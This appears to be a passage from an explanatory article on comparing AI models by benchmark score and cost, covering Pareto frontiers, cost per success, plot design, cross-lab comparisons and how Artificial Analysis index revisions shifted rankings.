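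Effort levels are often unevenly spaced along the cost axis. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, asked GPT-6.2 Astra for the same drawing of a pelican on a bicycle at several effort levels. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at high, 17.70 cents at xhigh and 88.71 cents at max. This is a single prompt, but when costs jump this much, a logarithmic axis keeps the cheaper points from crowding together at the left edge.

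The same method works with other quantities on the horizontal axis. Artificial Analysis also plots its index against output tokens per task, and OpenAI compared Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0 by minutes per task.

### Finding the Pareto frontier

One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both score and cost and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the points that no other point dominates. You can find it by sorting the points from cheapest to most expensive and keeping each one that scores higher than every cheaper point. If two points cost the same, only the higher-scoring one can be on the frontier.

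Artificial Analysis (2026) published figures on September 1 that make a small example:

| Model and effort level | Cost per task | Index score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max | $2.34 | 63 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | $2.72 | 65 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5, max | $3.14 | 62 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | $3.76 | 66 | Yes |

Opus 5 is the cheapest of the four, so it is on the frontier. Fable 5.1 at xhigh costs more but scores higher, so it is on the frontier too. Fable 5 is dominated because it costs more than both and scores lower. Switching from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would gain one point and save 80 cents per task. Fable 5.1 at max is the most expensive, but it is also on the frontier because its score of 66 is the highest.

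The cost of an extra point varies widely along the frontier. Moving from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 at xhigh adds two points for 38 cents per task, or 19 cents per point. Moving from xhigh to max adds one point for $1.04. Because the scores are rounded, the real gain from that last step could be almost nothing or almost two points, or anywhere in between.

A straight line between two frontier points shows the average costs and scores a user can get by choosing at random between the two options for each task, as the *Appendix for the article AI leaderboards are no longer useful* explains. For example, running half the tasks on Fable 5.1 at xhigh and half at max would cost an average of $3.24 per task and score about 65.5. This holds only when the cost axis is linear. On a logarithmic axis, a straight line between the two points shows a higher score than the mixture would achieve at the same cost.

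A frontier depends on which models and effort levels the tester included. These four points leave out every other company and all the lower effort levels, and a new model can push an old one off the frontier without any change in the old model. On September 9, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53 points each, at max effort, for $3.26 and $7.63 per task. Astra therefore dominated Fable 5.1 at that level, with an equal score at less than half the cost. (These figures can't go on the same chart as the four above, because they are on a different scale.)

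Artificial Analysis' results support part of OpenAI's claim to hold most of the cost-efficiency frontier. OpenAI named the Intelligence Index as one example, and every Astra effort level was on the frontier there, starting at $0.82 per task. By November 17, OpenAI's models held most of that frontier and Anthropic's and Meta's held the rest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

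A model can be on the frontier without being good value. The highest-scoring model is on it however much it costs, unless a cheaper one ties with it, and the cheapest model is on it however badly it performs.

### What a reader can see in the plot

A curve that flattens towards the right shows diminishing returns, which a table with one score per model would not show. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per task. With a harness that made it refine its answers repeatedly, it scored 54% at $31 per task. The harness added 23 points and multiplied the cost by about 38. The extra cost may be justified for a problem with a valuable answer, but it is hard to justify for routine work.

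Two curves can also cross, so neither model is better at every price. On Anthropic's chart for the office-work benchmark GDPval-AA v2, GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher than Opus 5 at low costs, and Opus 5 scores higher only at higher costs, as the software company eesel notes in its guide to Opus 5. A table of scores at max effort would show only Opus 5's lead, so a buyer with a small budget per task who relied on it would choose the model that scores lower at that budget.

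The plot can also show progress when the top score hasn't changed. On its Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis found no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort, but several of the new model's effort levels were on the cost frontier. On the Intelligence Index, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

A claim such as "a higher score at a fraction of the cost" compares two points on the plot, and the fraction depends on which points the lab picks. In the September example, Opus 5 costs 62% as much as Fable 5.1 at max, but 86% as much as Fable 5.1 at xhigh. Fable 5.1 scores only a point lower at xhigh than at max. A lab that wants to advertise a large saving has a reason to choose the rival's most expensive setting. A reader who can see the whole curve can check whether a cheaper setting scores almost as well.

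A reader with a fixed budget can draw a vertical line at the most they will pay per task and take the highest point on or to the left of it. Among the four options above, a limit of $2.50 leads to Opus 5, $3 or $3.50 to Fable 5.1 at xhigh, and $4 to Fable 5.1 at max. A reader who needs a minimum score can draw a horizontal line at that score and take the cheapest point on or above it. For a score of 65, that is Fable 5.1 at xhigh, which would cost $27,200 over 10,000 similar tasks, compared with $37,600 at max.

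## What a performance-versus-cost plot leaves out

In the last example, 10,000 tasks on Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort cost $37,600. At Anthropic's earlier prices, the same run would have cost about $51,600. A cost plot shows what a lab charges, and a lab can change its prices without changing the model or the computing power it uses.

### List prices and what users pay

The difference comes from cached input. Anthropic charged $1 per million tokens read from the cache for Fable 5 and $0.25 for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis estimated that this cut lowered Fable 5.1's cost from about $5.16 per task to $3.76. At a saving of $0.75 per million tokens, the $1.40 reduction corresponds to about 1.9 million cached tokens per task.

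The price cut also obscured how many more tokens Fable 5.1 used. The plot showed a 20% increase from Fable 5's cost of $3.14 per task. At equal prices, Fable 5.1 would have cost 64% more, close to its 70% increase in output tokens.

Plots normally use list prices, but many users pay more or less than that. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee up to a usage limit, and some heavy users estimate that this gives them a discount of around 90%. Users can also pay extra for more speed. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra at up to twice the speed for twice the price, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times the speed, also for twice the price.

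Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no single price. Signal65, an analyst firm, priced the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on a leased server and found that $100 covered 191 correct tasks, or 52 cents each. If the same server did half as much work, each task would cost about $1.05. In September 2026, an engineer at the software company OpenTeams counted only electricity as the cost of running some open models, reasoning that people would want the computer for games or work anyway. Critics replied that this ignores the cost of wear on the hardware.

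Some published costs are rough estimates, even when they are based on list prices. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which reran a 2024 benchmark of office tasks on newer models, estimated token counts from the length of the text and ignored the discount for cached input. The paper says cost "should be read as an ordering rather than an invoice". Even the ordering can be wrong for models with similar costs. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same input and output prices but different prices for cached input. A task with 2 million input tokens and 30,000 output tokens would cost $17.20 on either model without caching. If all the input came from the cache, it would cost $2.00 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $1.60 on Fable 5.2.

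### Cost per attempt and cost per success

Cost per task counts every attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose one model solves 40% of tasks at $1 per attempt and another solves 80% at $3. On a plot, the first model costs a third as much as the second. Per success, the first costs $1 / 0.4 = $2.50 and the second costs $3 / 0.8 = $3.75, so the first costs two-thirds as much.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) gives a formal version of this measure. For one model and one problem:

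cost-of-pass = *C* / *R*

Here *C* is the expected cost of an attempt and *R* is the probability that an attempt gives the correct answer. If attempts are independent, the model needs 1/*R* of them on average to succeed once. If it can never solve the problem, *R* is zero and the cost-of-pass is infinite.

Dividing a benchmark's average cost by its average score can give a misleading figure, because cost-of-pass is defined for one problem at a time. If a model always solves 40 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 60, at $1 per attempt, the division gives $2.50. But the model's cost-of-pass is $1 on each task it solves and infinite on the rest. Many real results are closer to this pattern than to a 40% chance on every task, as Anthropic's Toolathlon figures showed.

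Cost-of-pass also leaves out the cost of checking answers. If checking each attempt takes $5 of someone's time, the first model costs $6 / 0.4 = $15 per success and the second costs $8 / 0.8 = $10. The second model is cheaper per success when a check costs more than $1.

An uncaught failure may cost far more than the tokens. Signal65 put Fable 5.1 at $2.46 per correct task, 1.8 times as much as Claude Opus 5, but in its tests Fable 5.1 failed 7 of every 100 workflows, compared with 14 for Opus 5. Paying about $1.10 more per correct task is reasonable if a failure means losing a client, but probably not if it only means rerunning the task.

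An average cost can also hide very large differences between models. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of 77 long command-line tasks, models cost an average of $48.40 per task, but Hunyuan hy4 cost $3.70 and GPT-6 Astra $397. Running the whole set cost about $285 with hy4 and $30,581 with Astra. Hy4 cost $19 per solved task and Astra $838. These figures imply that hy4 solved 15 tasks and Astra 36 or 37, so each additional task Astra solved cost about $1,400.

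Most of the spending on this benchmark went to tasks that the models failed to solve, and to the last hour of work. A few such tasks can account for most of the average cost. If 95 tasks cost $1 each and five cost $41 each, the average is $3, and the five expensive tasks make up two thirds of the total. If the model fails all five, stopping each attempt at $5 would lower the average to $1.20 without lowering the score. The average doesn't show whether a spending limit would save money like this or cut off attempts that were about to succeed.

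### Dollars, tokens, turns or minutes

GPT-6 Astra costs more per task than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but uses fewer tokens, so their order on the horizontal axis depends on whether it shows dollars or tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists Astra's prices at 2.5 times Sol's. At max effort, Astra cost about 60% more per task than Sol on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. At Sol's prices, Astra's work would have cost about 36% less than Sol's (1.6 / 2.5 = 0.64).

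Token counts don't reliably track cost or computing power. On Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, Astra used a third of Sol's tokens per task. Its price per token was 2.5 times Sol's, so it should have cost about 17% less per task, but it cost about 15% more. Astra probably used a more expensive mix of tokens, which a simple total doesn't show because it counts a cached token at $1 per million the same as an output token at $50 per million. A large model also needs more computing power for each token than a small one does.

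The choice of axis can decide which companies appear on the Pareto frontier. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on the frontier for cost per task. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only non-OpenAI model on the frontier for output tokens per task, so Meta's models were on the cost frontier because of their low prices.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the computer-use benchmark, compares models by both tokens and turns, where a turn is one look at the screen followed by one or more actions. Claude Opus 4.8 used the most tokens of any model tested but among the fewest turns, because it could carry out several actions in one turn. It reached the highest score, 20.6%, in about 103 turns. GPT-5.5 scored about 14% with only 37,000 output tokens per task, far fewer than any Claude model needed for a similar score. Tokens matter more to someone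 paying the bill, unlike someone whose main concern is the time spent on a slow website at each turn.

A performance-versus-cost plot leaves out time. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, notes that Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to start an answer, and considers it suitable for overnight work but not for conversation. The faster mode could cut its average time per task on the Intelligence Index from 45 minutes to 18 at best, and raise the cost from $26.54 to about $53. On a plot of score against dollars, the faster mode would look like a waste of money because the plot doesn't show the time saved.

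### Log axes, cut axes and joined lines

The OpenTeams engineer mainly objected to the logarithmic cost axis on Artificial Analysis' chart. The chart included models that cost $0.015, $0.032 and $3.69 per task, so the most expensive cost almost 250 times as much as the cheapest. The engineer argued that the log axis hid how large this gap was, and how little the difference between the two cheap models mattered.

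Other programmers objected that switching from the cheapest model to the next one still doubles a user's bill, and that a log axis makes the Pareto frontier easier to see. The engineer's linear version squeezed the cheap models together so tightly that it needed a second, zoomed-in chart. But some readers were also frustrated that Artificial Analysis offered no way to switch between the two scales.

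The same three models would be spaced very differently on two charts that are both 10 centimetres wide:

| Switch | Extra cost for 10,000 tasks | Distance on a linear axis ($0 to $3.69) | Distance on a log axis ($0.01 to $10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.015 to $0.032 | $170 | 0.05 cm | 1.1 cm |
| $0.032 to $3.69 | $36,580 | 9.9 cm | 6.9 cm |

A linear cost axis shows the difference between models in dollars, which a buyer with a known number of tasks needs, while a log axis shows the ratio between their costs. The log axis is the better default for a public chart because readers run anything from ten tasks to ten million, and a linear axis would make the cheap models unreadable for all of them. The engineer is right that a log axis is easy to misread, though, so the expensive points need dollar labels.

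The engineer's charts drew criticism for a vertical axis that didn't start at zero. Artificial Analysis also cuts this axis, and Willison describes a version of its chart that runs from 20 to 65 in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. A cut axis is less misleading with points than with bars, because readers judge a bar by its length. Zero on a composite index also has little practical meaning, since a model that scores 20 may be as useless for a given job as one that scores 0.

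An axis that shows only part of the scale exaggerates the benefit of extra effort. Fable 5.1 scored from 58 to 66 on the Intelligence Index across its five effort levels. Its curve would climb more than half the height of a chart with an axis from 55 to 70, but only 8% of the height of one with an axis from 0 to 100.

Artificial Analysis also shades part of the chart green and labels it the "most attractive quadrant". Willison found DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 at the far left edge of this area, scoring 50 at about $0.028 per task. That is a very good deal if a score of 50 is enough, but someone whose work needs a 60 would have to use a different model.

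Lines between points can suggest results that nobody measured. Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.1 at 65 points for $2.72 per task at xhigh effort, and at 66 points for $3.76 at max. A line joining the two suggests that a customer could choose a setting that costs $3.20, but Anthropic offers no effort level between xhigh and max. Labeled points without a line would be clearer.

The comparison also depends on which rival models and effort levels the plot includes. On a chart of index score against output tokens, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 matched or beat every model that scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol did at medium effort. Sol at medium used 12 million tokens, slightly fewer than the 13.1 million that Fable 5.1 used at low. A chart that showed Sol only at max effort would leave out this lower-token option.

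### A higher score at 5% of the cost

OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost, a comparison that is hard to check. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from projects that professionals had completed at work. A model gets a task description, input files and a virtual computer with the software the job requires. A program then scores the model's output from 0 to 1 against a reference or a set of criteria. Only 150 of the original 1,490 tasks are public.

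Fable 5.2's results leave out nine fallback tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for 122 public tasks, helps show roughly how much they matter. It lists GPT-6 Astra at 73.1%, and OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher, according to Newsroom America. If OpenAI used v1.1, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 72.8%.

If Fable 5.2's score covers the other 113 tasks, full marks on the nine missing tasks would raise it to 74.8%, and zeros would lower it to 67.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra would still lead by 3.5 to 10.9 points. With so few tasks, a lead near 3.5 points could easily be due to chance.

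The lead may also depend on which measure OpenAI used. The v1.1 leaderboard gives an average score, which includes partial credit, and a pass rate, which doesn't. GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on average score (73.1% against 71.6%) but behind on pass rate (42.6% against 43.4%). OpenAI's September figure for Astra, 59.3%, matches the average score on the previous leaderboard, so OpenAI's November comparison probably uses average scores too.

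The previous leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, covers 147 public tasks and includes estimated costs:

| Model | Harness | Average score | Cost of the run | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Claude Code | 63.2% | $1,340 | 4.2 billion | 25.9 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 59.3% | $1,100 | 580.6 million | 6.3 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 56.5% | $318 | 929.8 million | 5.8 million |

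OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than a third as much as GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark, which would be less than $367 for these 147 tasks. If $367 were 5% of what Fable 5.2 cost, Fable 5.2 would have cost about $7,300, more than five times what Opus 5.5 cost. That is high but possible for a model that wrote almost four times the median number of output tokens on the Intelligence Index.

The nine excluded tasks probably explain little of the twentyfold cost gap. They make up 7% of the 122 tasks, so they could account for much of it only if Fable 5.2's cost included them and they were extremely expensive. Running Fable 5.2 at a lower effort level could narrow the gap more. Fable 5.1's output tokens varied elevenfold between low and max effort. If Fable 5.2's vary by a similar amount and its cost falls in proportion, its cheapest setting would still cost nearly twice as much as GPT-6.2 Astra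 and would probably score lower than max.

OpenAI's model therefore probably does have a large cost advantage, but the leaderboards don't include enough data to confirm the 5% figure. The v1.1 leaderboard lists running time and output tokens, but not costs or input tokens. Cost can't be estimated from output tokens alone, because at $50 per million they account for only $315 of the $1,100 that GPT-6 Astra cost to run on the previous version. To check the claim, a reader would need each model's effort level and harness, its token counts by type, the prices applied, and its score and cost on every task. The reader could then remove the same nine tasks from both models' results and compare them again.

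### How quickly a plot goes out of date

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. They took token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs and multiplied them by prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, for April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a set of contest mathematics problems and SWE-bench Verified. For each one, they fitted this equation:

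log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit of a score *Y* is ln(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price changes when the score stays the same. With natural logarithms and time in years, a β₂ of −1.6 means the price falls fivefold each year, and −2.3 means it falls tenfold.

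The main estimate of how fast prices fell includes only models that were on the Pareto frontier when they came out. With all models included, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two. On GPQA Diamond, the rate also varied with the score, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest-scoring group to 31-fold for the highest. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is much less certain because it is based on 21 prices for 19 models.

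Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token of models reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Gundlach and colleagues instead used the price of running the whole benchmark, which accounts for newer models using more tokens. They also left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Their figures are a better guide to the horizontal axis of a cost plot, but are based on the lowest price any provider charged, so customers of other providers may pay more.

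The price of running the best models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while the price of reaching a given score fell. On the plot, the frontier therefore moves left over time at any given score, and its top end extends further to the right. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

At the estimated rate, the lowest price for a given score halves about every four to five months, so a six-month-old plot would overstate that price by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. Prices have sometimes fallen much faster recently. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost, less than 11 weeks after Astra's launch. At the estimated rate, the cost would have fallen to between 62% and 72% of Astra's in that time.

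### When a plot replaces a table

Readers have to estimate a model's score and cost from an unlabelled point on a plot, while a table gives the exact score. On a log axis from $0.02 to $3, misjudging a point's position by 2% of the axis changes the cost estimate by about 10%. The same error on a vertical axis from 20 to 65 changes the score estimate by 0.9 points, which is more than the 0.4 points that separate the top three models in OpenAI's DeepSWE row.

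A table has room for many more benchmarks than a set of cost plots. Plotting every row of OpenAI's tables for Astra, with five effort levels for each of the six models, would take 40 charts showing 1,200 scores and their costs. A lab that publishes only cost plots has to choose a few benchmarks, which gives it another chance to pick those that suit its model.

A performance-versus-cost plot may leave out the benchmarks on which a model got worse as it became more efficient. In Artificial Analysis' tests on the office-work benchmark GDPval-AA v2, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored about 45 Elo points lower. GPT-6.2 Sol improved by 2 points over GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but lost 3 on the Coding Agent Index, mainly because of a 14-point drop on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a question-answering test where the new model more often left out key facts.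 A buyer who looked only at the Intelligence Index plot would see a better model at a low cost and would miss that drop.

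## Comparing models from different labs

A launch table usually includes competitors' scores, so a reader can compare two labs without opening a second document. But the lab that made the table chose the rows, and it may have copied the competitor's numbers from a test with a different setup. Comparing it with the other lab's table shows which results hold up. The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep only the benchmarks that both labs report.
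2. Check that the version, the set of tasks and the scoring rule match.
3. Check the harness, tools and effort level.
4. Note who ran each score.
5. If a model appears in both tables, compare its two scores. If they differ, look for the reason before using the row.

### Two tables with five benchmarks in common

OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra have 40 rows, and Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 covers 14 benchmarks. Five benchmark names appear in both. So do two models, Astra and Fable 5.1, which makes it possible to check one lab's numbers against the other's:

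| Benchmark | Astra (OpenAI's table) | Astra (Anthropic's table) | Fable 5.1 (OpenAI's table) | Fable 5.1 (Anthropic's table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 41.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 57.2% | 65.0% | 65.6% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 64.6% | 68.1% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| OSWorld, offline tasks | 72.6% (version 2.0) | 79.5% (version 2.1) | – | 83.5% (version 2.1) |
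| FrontierCode | 53.3% (version 1.1, Main) | 42.8% (version 2.0) | 50.9% (version 1.1, Main) | 32.4% (version 2.0) |

The second step excludes FrontierCode because the labs used different versions of it. Even the gap between the models depends on the version. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.4 points on version 1.1 and by 10.4 points on version 2.0.

OSWorld scores can't be compared for the same reason. Both labs used the offline tasks and gave partial credit, but Anthropic's page doesn't explain what changed between versions 2.0 and 2.1. Scores for a second model on both versions would help show whether the newer version is easier for all models. OpenAI's table has a dash for Fable 5.1, so readers can't interpret Astra's 6.9-point rise.

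OpenAI and Anthropic use the same version of Terminal-Bench-Science, but their scores for Astra differ by 3.5 points. Anthropic gives no reason on its page. Effort level is unlikely to be the cause, since OpenAI reports Astra's best score at any level and Anthropic's score is still higher. The labs may have used different harnesses. OpenAI's row also seems to mix results from different setups. Its 52.6% for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's run, while its 30.0% for Claude Opus 5 matches the public leaderboard, which Vellum says ran three trials per task in Claude Code.

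Chance could also explain the gap. Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for this benchmark, but that mostly reflects which 70 tasks it contains, which can't cause a difference between two runs on the same tasks. The only chance variation between those runs is in the results of individual attempts. Anthropic says that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails most of these tasks, so a reasonable guess for the average variance within a task is 0.11. With three attempts per task, the standard error of the difference between two runs is √(2 × 0.11 / (3 × 70)), or about 3.2 points. With ten attempts it would be 1.8 points, and a 3.5-point gap would be more surprising.

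Anthropic's and OpenAI's tables give Astra the same score on Humanity's Last Exam, perhaps because Anthropic copied OpenAI's number. Neither table lists the tools each model had, and a better search tool could easily raise a model's score by several points.

Only the AutomationBench row comes close to passing every step. The two labs' figures probably match because both come from Zapier, whose leaderboard Anthropic credited in an earlier launch, so the agreement isn't a replication. But Artificial Analysis provides outside support for the figures. It ran 657 private AutomationBench tasks, of which Astra completed 41.6% and Fable 5.1 completed 32.1%.

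Six of OpenAI's 40 rows, including two for FrontierCode, share a benchmark name with a row in Anthropic's table. Three of those six also use the same version of the benchmark, and for one of those three, the same tester probably ran both models. In that row, Fable 5.2 scores 51.4% and Astra 41.4%, which is fairly good evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at business workflows. Fable 5.2 also leads by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by 6.5 or 10 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, depending on which score for Astra is right. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 sets a new standard in coding, but the two tables share no coding row that can be used to compare the models.

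A row that only one lab published can be more useful than one that multiple labs published if an outsider tested every model in it. Anthropic's table includes Elo ratings on AA-Briefcase, the office-work benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs. Fable 5.1's rating of 1669 matches Artificial Analysis' own leaderboard, which gives an interval of ±8 points. Fable 5.2 is rated 1785 and Astra 1569, and on the usual Elo scale that 216-point lead means Fable 5.2 would win about 78% of comparisons.

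### What changes when one tester runs every model

Terminal-Bench 4.0 shows how much a lead can depend on who ran the test. The first column of scores below comes from OpenAI's launch table, which uses Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1. The second comes from Artificial Analysis, which ran every model in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple harness:

| Model | OpenAI's table | Artificial Analysis |
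|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% |

Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 grows from 2.1 points to 7.1. Anthropic had tested Fable 5.1 in its own Claude Code, which may suit the model better. The OpenAI models don't show a similar advantage in OpenAI's own harness. Astra scored 56% when Artificial Analysis ran it in OpenAI's Codex for a separate coding index, slightly less than in mini-swe-agent. As with ARC Prize's two harnesses, the common setup is fairer for comparing models.

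A tester may also change the benchmark itself. On GDP.pdf, the set of questions about professional documents, Fable 5.1 scores about 85% in Anthropic's system card and 26.2% in a September report by Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis counts only attempts that meet every grading criterion, while Anthropic's figure is probably the average share of criteria met. Artificial Analysis also gives some models page images and extracted text, whereas Surge AI, which built the benchmark, sends the original PDF. Artificial Analysis warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Surge AI's.

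Artificial Analysis covers the widest range of new models and publishes its methods in detail. Vals AI concentrates on professional work in fields such as law and finance. It keeps some of its questions private, which makes it harder for labs to train on them and for outsiders to find mistakes in them. Epoch AI runs fewer tests itself and combines its results with those from elsewhere, using a statistical method that can compare models that were never run on the same test.

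### Linking benchmarks through shared models

Ho and colleagues describe the method. Every AI model gets one number for its capability, *C*. Every benchmark gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The predicted score is:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Scores stay near 0% for models far below that difficulty and near 100% for models far above it.

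Suppose model A scores 73% on benchmark X, and model B scores 73% on benchmark Y. Nobody has run either model on the other benchmark, so the two scores alone can't be compared. But a third model, L, scored 50% on X and 27% on Y. If both slopes are 1, L's capability equals the difficulty of X and is one unit below the difficulty of Y, because σ(−1) is 0.27, so Y is one unit harder than X. A and B are each one unit above the difficulty of the benchmark they were run on, so B is one unit more capable than A. The formula predicts that B would score 88% on X.

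The researchers did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about 19% of the 6,802 possible combinations, and kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks. They then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Adding the same amount to every *C* and *D* wouldn't change any prediction, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

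The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with newer data and rescaled numbers. Its main advantage over a simple average is that it can follow progress after a benchmark saturates, because results from models tested on both the old and new benchmarks connect the two. A simple average has to start again whenever its benchmarks change.

The links can also introduce errors. In the example above, suppose L would normally have scored 50% on Y, but refusals or a poor harness lowered its score to 27%. X and Y would then be equally hard, and B's lead over A would be false. With many shared models, one bad score matters less, but a problem that affects a whole family of models won't average out. Many of the outside results in Epoch AI's data come from different harnesses, so the method has the same problems that the five-step comparison is meant to remove.

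New benchmarks are another weak point. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the curve and give little information about how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues therefore think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests.

The scale is also too coarse to rank models of similar capability. GPT-4 had an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high effort, 2.65, while the ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the rate the paper estimated. The same data suggested that one lab's models are better at coding and another's at reading images, but a single number can't show this. The index helps identify which generation a model belongs to, but a buyer choosing between two current models would learn more from tests of the work they need done.

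### How Astra caught up without changing

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in version 5.0, according to its methodology. The tests fall into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25% of the index. The index converts a model's Elo rating on AA-Briefcase to a score with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000 and weights it at 15%, so 100 Elo points are worth 0.75 points on the index. The result depends directly on which tests are included, unlike with Epoch AI's method.

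In September 2026, the choice of tests decided which lab was in first place. These are the scores at max effort for two models that did not change:

| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task, Fable 5.1 | Cost per task, Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (in use at Astra's launch) | 66 | 61 | $3.76 | – |
| 4.3 (in use by September 9) | 53 | 53 | $7.63 | $3.26 |
| 5 (from October) | 49 | 57 | about $13 | $6.24 |

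OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces Artificial Analysis's first assessment, that Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and cost more. On September 4, the day after Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.1.1 of the index with version 4.2, removing GPQA Diamond, which was saturated, and adding AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Fable 5.1 still ranked first, but Astra's lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points to 4.

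The two new tests probably did little to bring Astra closer to Fable 5.1. Astra's 7-point lead on GDP.pdf was worth 0.7 index points at the test's 10% weight, but Fable 5.1's lead on AA-Briefcase, about 100 Elo points in later ratings, would be worth about the same under version 5's formula. The lower weight of the older tests probably mattered more. GDPval-AA v2 and τ³-Banking, a test of customer service, had made up the agents category, which was 34% of the index. Version 4.2 cut their combined weight to 15%, and Astra had done worse than Sol on GDPval-AA v2.

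Version 4.3 of the index followed within days. It replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, which gives partial credit, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. Fable 5.1 had scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which left little room for any model to pull ahead. Astra's 7.1-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 adds 0.7 points to its lead on the index. After these changes, both models scored 53 on the index.

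A revision one day after a major launch looks bad, especially when it helps the new model. Artificial Analysis says it had planned the changes for months but delayed them to keep the index stable through recent launches. Its reasons for the changes are sound, since some of the old tests had become too easy and private tests are harder to game. Private tests or answers made up 20% of the weight in version 4.1, 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5. Nothing suggests that the company wanted to help OpenAI, but a reader who saw only one of the three rankings would have been too confident about which model was better.

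Fable 5.1's cost per task doubled between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 because the newer index contains longer tasks, while Anthropic's prices stayed the same. An AA-Briefcase task can take up to 500 turns and draw on a large collection of business files, whereas GPQA Diamond consisted of multiple-choice questions. On version 5, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cost per task of $4.47 at low effort and a 2.9-fold range across effort levels, so the most expensive level costs about $13. The ratio of Fable 5.1's cost to Astra's has been steadier than the dollar amounts, at 2.3 on version 4.3 and about 2.1 on version 5.

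Small updates to an index can also change its scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed three of its grading models and updated τ³-Banking. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. An index score therefore needs its full version number and a date. Sebastian Raschka, who republishes the results on his website, records the date of each download and checks the index version before updating a score.

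### Models that refuse or switch during a test

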